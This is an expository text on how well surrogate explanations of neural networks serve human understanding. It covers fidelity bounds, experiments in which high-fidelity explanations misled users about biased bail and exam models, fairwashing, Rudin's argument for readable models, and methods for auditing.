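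The other experiments also tested whether people can use the readable model, and several involved no network. Piltaver and colleagues trained most of their trees on data about real animals and built the smallest by hand, and the rules about aliens were also written by hand. These studies are good evidence of how well people read such models, but someone who consults a surrogate to understand a network needs to predict the network's output.

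The two abilities are connected by a simple bound. Let s be the share of inputs on which a reader correctly predicts the tree's output, and f the tree's fidelity on the same inputs. When the reader matches the tree and the tree matches the network, the reader matches the network. The share of inputs on which both happen is s + f minus the share on which at least one happens, and the latter cannot exceed 1. Therefore

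share on which the reader predicts the network ≥ s + f − 1

The reader also predicts the network correctly on at most a share 1 − |s − f| of inputs. The reader and the network must differ whenever exactly one of them matches the tree, which happens on at least a share |s − f| of inputs.

The table assumes a reader who follows the tree correctly 95% of the time and combines this with fidelity figures from earlier examples.

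| Inputs | Fidelity of the surrogate | Reader predicts the network |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 98% | 93–97% |
| Near the diagonal boundary of the 26-leaf tree | 75% | 70–80% |
| A group of 4% in which half the outputs agree | 50% | 45–55% |
| The network's errors on one of Towell and Shavlik's DNA problems | 31% | 26–36% |

A reader who follows the tree almost perfectly can therefore predict the network's output no better than a coin toss for one group of people, and worse than that on inputs the network gets wrong. Practice with the tree would not help, because even at s = 100% the reader predicts the network correctly on exactly a share f of inputs, which is 31% in the last row.

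Readers are less accurate on counterfactual questions, and the changed inputs often lie near the boundary, where the tree is also less accurate. If s is 80% and f is 75%, the guaranteed share is only 55%.

The bound requires s and f to be measured on the same distribution of inputs, and published figures seldom are. Researchers measure fidelity on a random sample, but they choose the questions they give human readers so as to cover easy and hard cases evenly or to vary one property at a time. A figure such as Piltaver and colleagues' 97.6% is an average over their questions, not over the animals a user would meet. To use the bound, researchers would have to draw the readers' questions at random from the fidelity test set.

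The sampling errors in the two measurements also add up. Suppose a tree agrees with the network on 392 of 400 inputs, and readers correctly predict the tree's output on 190 of 200. These estimates of 98% and 95% suggest that readers would predict the network's output correctly at least 93% of the time. The lower ends of the 95% Wilson intervals are about 96.1% and 91.0%, and using them instead reduces that minimum to about 87%.

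Readers may also predict a network well without any surrogate. By the same reasoning as for s and f, if a doctor is right on 90% of cases and a network on 97%, the two must agree on at least 87%. If doctors with a tree predicted the network correctly on 93% of cases, the tree could have added at most six percentage points. In a pilot study by Yuan and colleagues, people answered questions about diabetes rules by intuition and barely looked at the rules. Yuan and colleagues then renamed age and body mass index as minerals, which solved the problem for a study of how people read rules. A study of whether people understand a real network has to keep the real names, so it needs a group without the surrogate to show what readers already knew.

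An experiment can skip the bound and directly score a reader's predictions of the network's outputs, as Zhong and colleagues did in their experiment with planted trees, using the language model GPT-4.1 as the reader. Using a language model makes it practical to repeat the test over hundreds of networks. However, a language model does not tire over forty rules as a person might, and its response time does not indicate how long a person would take. Also giving GPT-4.1 the planted trees, written out in words, would have separated its own mistakes from errors in the written rules, because any wrong prediction it made from a tree, on inputs where the network follows that tree, would be its own mistake.

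## How high-fidelity explanations mislead people

People use a surrogate to predict a network's outputs and to decide whether to use the network. A judge or a bank's board may approve a model because its extracted rules look reasonable. That makes sense only if the rules include the features the model actually uses, which high fidelity does not guarantee.

### Perfect agreement on the wrong feature

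Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, call an explanation misleading if it leads people to trust a model they would reject, or reject a model they would trust, if they knew how it worked. For their proofs, they assume users accept a surrogate if it names the features they want, omits the features they object to, and agrees with the model often enough.

Their first theorem is that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead in this sense, and the proof needs only two features. Let x1 be an acceptable feature that follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and let x2 be a prohibited feature that always equals x1. The model outputs 1 when x2 ≥ 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x1 ≥ 0. As with the lender's debts and missed payments, the surrogate has 100% fidelity but omits the feature the model uses. Their outputs differ only on artificial inputs, such as x1 = 1 and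 x2 = −1.

Real features seldom match perfectly, so a second theorem covers approximate cases. It depends on three quantities:

- a is the disagreement rate between the model and the best surrogate that may use any feature.
- r is the disagreement rate between the model and the best acceptable substitute for it, however complex.
- s is the fidelity that a surrogate of this substitute loses if it has to be acceptable as well.

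An acceptable surrogate then exists that disagrees with the original model on at most a + 2r + s of inputs. The proof uses the fact that if two models disagree on an input, any third model disagrees with at least one of them. If a is 1%, r is 0.5% and s is 0.2%, some acceptable surrogate has a fidelity of at least 97.8%. The value of r is small when other features nearly determine the prohibited one, as postcode may for race.

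### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such surrogates change people's decisions. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail and asked which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant will flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

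Using records of about 32,000 defendants, the researchers built a model that used race and gender, which the students wanted left out, and ignored the two features they wanted included. One of its rules classed Black men who did not pay rent as risky. The researchers then extracted three explanations of the model, controlling which of the four features each could mention. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one explanation, and asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

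| What the students saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Of the three explanations, the students trusted the one with the highest fidelity least. Their written reasons also depended mainly on whether they had seen race and gender, and warning them that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the effect.

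The groups were small. The percentages fit 1 student of 11, 7 of 10, 1 of 10 and 8 of 9, which add up to 40 students rather than 41. Even so, the main effect is too large to be chance. The 95% Wilson interval is 2–38% for students who saw the model and 57–98% for those who saw Explanation 3. The difference between 70% and 88% is less reliable, because it would shrink by more than half if one fewer student had trusted the model after seeing Explanation 3.

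The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from it. It used only one model, which was itself a set of rules, so students could read it and provide a baseline. The same program produced the model and its explanations, so their fidelity may be higher than it would be for rules extracted from a network. The students had also just listed the features they objected to, which may have made them look for race and gender. No group judged a fair model, so the experiment shows that students' trust depended on the features they were shown, but not that they could tell good models from bad ones.

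Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the model instead of giving them one fixed explanation. The remaining six students used an interactive tool that could, for example, describe the model's decisions separately for each race. Only one of the six trusted the model, but with so few people, the 95% interval for the share of users who would trust it runs from 3% to 56%. When asked about race, such a tool gives separate rules for each race even if the model ignores race, so some of the six might have rejected a fair model for the same reason.

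### When people notice a bad model

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) seems to show the opposite. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The analysis covered 286 of the 327 participants recruited. The classifiers were right on 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets, and the worst was trained on reversed labels.

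Some participants also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that mattered most to the classifier or words picked at random. To measure fidelity, the researchers gave the classifier only the highlighted words and checked whether its answer stayed the same. The answer stayed the same for 97% to 100% of tweets with the words that mattered most and 72% to 77% with random words. The table shows the average trust that participants reported.

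| Classifier accuracy | Decisive words | Random words | No highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and no explanation raised reported trust. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that high-fidelity explanations cannot lead people to trust a bad classifier. But this classifier was wrong about nearly every tweet, and participants had already judged the tweets themselves, so they could see its mistakes. The law students had no comparable way to detect the bail model's racial bias, because a defendant's file does not show that the model would have decided differently for someone of another race.

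Participants' behavior also differed from what they reported. The researchers counted how often people dropped a correct label because the classifier gave a wrong one. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 36% of possible cases when the decisive words were highlighted, 17% with random words highlighted and 6% with no highlighting. A truthful explanation thus made people more likely to accept a good classifier's mistakes. The estimate is rough because each condition had about 32 people, and each person had only about one chance to be misled by this classifier.

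Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed that accurate information that leaves out what matters can lead people to trust a bad model. Their model predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it predicted that everyone would pass (94.8%). The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates, and all the information they saw was true. Some saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction, others also saw accuracy statistics, and a third group also saw charts of the candidate's scores and the results of similar candidates.

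No participant worked out the rule. Those who saw the most information agreed with 82.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also reported more trust than the group that saw the least (an average score of 25.3 against 16.8). Ratings of racial fairness rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7 with more information, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not change significantly.

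A one-line surrogate, "if Black and male, fail; otherwise pass", would have described this model completely. No one would have found this rule by measuring fidelity alone. If Black men made up 2% of the candidates, a surrogate that passed everyone would match the model on 98% of candidates and show no difference between groups.

Explanations that do contain the relevant information can make people more critical. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested several displays that explain single predictions, including anchors, with 818 non-experts. The better people understood biased models, the less they trusted them, mainly because they noticed the bias. Making a model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, but changing the display so that people noticed less of the same bias also raised it, by 0.19. The style of an explanation can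 also affect which problems people find. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared four styles with more than 160 participants and found that some were better at exposing unfairness across a whole model, and others at exposing inconsistent treatment of particular cases.

### Surrogates that make unfair models look fair

A model's owner may have an interest in choosing a surrogate that makes the model look fairer than it is. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing*, where they imagine a company that has to explain its decisions to people who are suing it. Many rule lists match the company's model about equally well, so the company can search among them for one that treats demographic groups more equally than the model does.

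They tried this on two forests of decision trees and measured unfairness by the parity gap. On census records, the model's gap between men and women was 13 percentage points, while a rule list with 90.8% fidelity had a gap of 5.8 points. On records of rearrest in Florida, the model's gap between racial groups was 17 points and the rule list's was 8, but the list's fidelity was only 74.8%. An auditor who asked for the fidelity figure would have reason to reject this second list, because it disagrees with the model in a quarter of cases.

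*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to neural networks, two more data sets and four measures of unfairness. For every measure, it found surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the model. The fidelity figures below are for logistic regression surrogates and hold across three types of model.

| Prediction | Parity gap of the network | Fidelity of surrogates at most half as unfair |
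|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 16 points | Above 92% |
| Customer accepts a bank's offer | 9 points | Above 96% |
| Rearrest within two years | 28 points | Above 81% |
| Credit card default | 3 points | Above 90% |

Fidelity was lowest where the surrogate had to hide the most unfairness. The default network had a gap of only 3 points, so a surrogate that halves it hides little. The income network is the most worrying case, because a surrogate can hide half of a substantial gap and still match the network on more than 90% of inputs.

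Testing the surrogates on new people did not reliably reveal that they were misleading, because their fidelity and measured unfairness stayed about the same. The surrogates also often matched other models. One agreed with the income network on 95% of cases and with three other models on 93% to 95%. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had limited the surrogate's unfairness gap to 5 points and the network's own gap was only 6. There was almost no difference to conceal. All four models were also about 85% accurate on the same task, and accurate models tend to agree.

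One check for fairwashing is to compare fidelity between groups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2026 paper, describes large differences as a possible sign of fairwashing, but notes that any imperfect surrogate will have some. A surrogate can also have equal fidelity for both groups and still understate the network's parity gap. Suppose it disagrees with the network only by approving an extra 4% of all women and refusing an extra 4% of all men. Fidelity is 96% for both groups, but the surrogate's parity gap is 8 points smaller than the network's, enough to halve the gap of the income network. An auditor therefore has to count the applicants whom only the surrogate approves separately from those whom only the network approves.

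As another check, Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a single fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence about the network. They found a wider range for income than for rearrest, which fits the fidelity figures in the table.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

A surrogate can be less faithful for one group even when nobody intends to deceive. On the bar exam data, Balagopalan and colleagues found that small trees approximating a neural network had a fidelity shortfall of 11.5 points for the worst-off racial group. For the same network, the shortfall was 13.5 points with an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, and 21.4 points with LIME, even though LIME's overall fidelity was above 85%. When LIME explained a logistic regression model instead, the shortfall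 was only 2 points, perhaps because LIME's linear form suits such a model.

Fidelity differed this much between groups even in surrogates that nobody had manipulated, so a difference alone does not show that someone has fairwashed a model.

After the researchers retrained the bar exam network to treat racial groups more equally, the average difference in the tree's fidelity between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the average difference in how well the tree's scores ranked the network's yes cases above its no cases rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. A reader who saw only one of these measures could conclude that the gap between groups had shrunk or that it had grown, depending on the measure.

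*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found similar differences with text: the faithfulness, complexity and robustness of explanations differed between male and female inputs. Its test sentences include pairs that differ only in words such as "he" and "she", so differences in subject matter cannot be the cause.

How much harm this does is uncertain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and estimated that unequal fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants a year, or about one in 300. They took their assumptions about how explanations sway people from experiments on a different task, so the figure only illustrates the risk.

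### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build and use readable models for decisions about health or liberty, so that people don't have to rely on surrogates. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS is probably not linear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

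Here, a surrogate that included race may have led people to condemn a model that did not use it. The bail experiment produced the opposite error, in which an explanation that omitted race led people to trust a model that used it. The two-feature proof covers both errors because x1 and x2 can be swapped. Rudin's point is about what the model uses, but a score that ignores race can still produce very different results for racial groups, and anyone with the scores can measure that difference without a surrogate.

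She contrasts COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information, with a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from Florida records. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. Clerks are also less likely to make mistakes when filling it in. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

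The example is strong evidence that courts could do without COMPAS, but weaker evidence about neural networks. COMPAS is not a network, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The rule list is as accurate as COMPAS and could replace it, but it does not explain the decisions COMPAS has already made, because equally accurate models can decide the same case differently. The list also uses sex, which the law students wanted a bail model to leave out. Being readable does not make the list fair, but it lets people see which rules they object to.

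Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong", because if a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. This argument is sound for surrogates short enough to read. The exact trees extracted from ReLU networks are an exception, since they match the network on every input but are too hard to read to replace it in a courtroom.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. She finds little difference between methods on tables of meaningful features, and has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs an unreadable model. The benchmark results are more mixed. Craven and Shavlik's networks clearly beat ordinary trees at predicting heart disease, though TREPAN's trees came close to the networks. Eshbaugh's network clearly beat a linear model at predicting insurance costs. Neither comparison included the best readable model that a modern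 solver could find, so they do not refute her. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce an unreadable model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would provide the missing evidence.

Another proposal is to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would be more accurate, but judging by the bail experiment, it may not prevent people from being misled. The students had read that the explanations showed only correlations, yet most of those whose explanations left out race and gender still trusted the model.

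Jacovi and Goldberg object that a model is not readable just because its developers describe it that way. Many researchers considered a network's attention weights a built-in explanation, until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the network's reasoning. The objection matters for networks with one supposedly readable part, but less for the CORELS list, where the rules are the whole computation. Researchers would still have to test whether judges understand those rules.

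The experiments give Rudin some support. Both used models small enough to print. Ten of the eleven students who read the bail model itself rejected it, and anyone shown the single rule in the bar exam study would have seen the problem at once.

### Surrogates as audit tools

Many organisations will keep using networks that nobody can read, and auditors need some way to examine them. If the auditor fits the surrogate tree, the owner cannot choose a flattering one. Chance can still produce a misleading tree, because many trees with similar fidelity may use different features, but the auditor can fit several and investigate their differences.

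*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) extracts decision trees from language models to look for gender bias. It also derives how many examples are enough to guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that a tree's rate of disagreement with the model stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee accounts for chance in sampling, but it limits only the overall rate, so all the permitted disagreement may still fall on one small group.

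Auditors can answer some questions more directly by querying the network than by using a surrogate. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested a small language model as a surrogate for a classifier of hateful language. The surrogate needed about 500 to 750 queries to give a good estimate of the classifier's disparity between groups, and the researchers decided not to base their audit on it. With 500 queries on real applicants, half from each group, an auditor can estimate a lender's parity gap directly to within about 9 percentage points. A surrogate is more useful for suggesting where to look. If a tree disfavors applicants from one district, the auditor can take real applications, change only the district, and see how the network responds.

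According to Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an auditor who has only observed data must make assumptions about causes to determine whether explanations are fair. An auditor who can also query the network with changed inputs needs fewer assumptions, but changing the district alone will not show whether the network reconstructs it from other features.

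A dishonest owner can also design a model to behave differently on artificial queries. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an earlier attack in which a model discriminates on realistic inputs but relies on a harmless feature when it receives the unusual inputs that LIME and similar programs generate. The paper's measure of explanation quality, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the false ones in these tests. But if a harmless feature and a prohibited one match in every record, as in the two-feature proof, no measure based on those records and the model's outputs can show which one the model uses.
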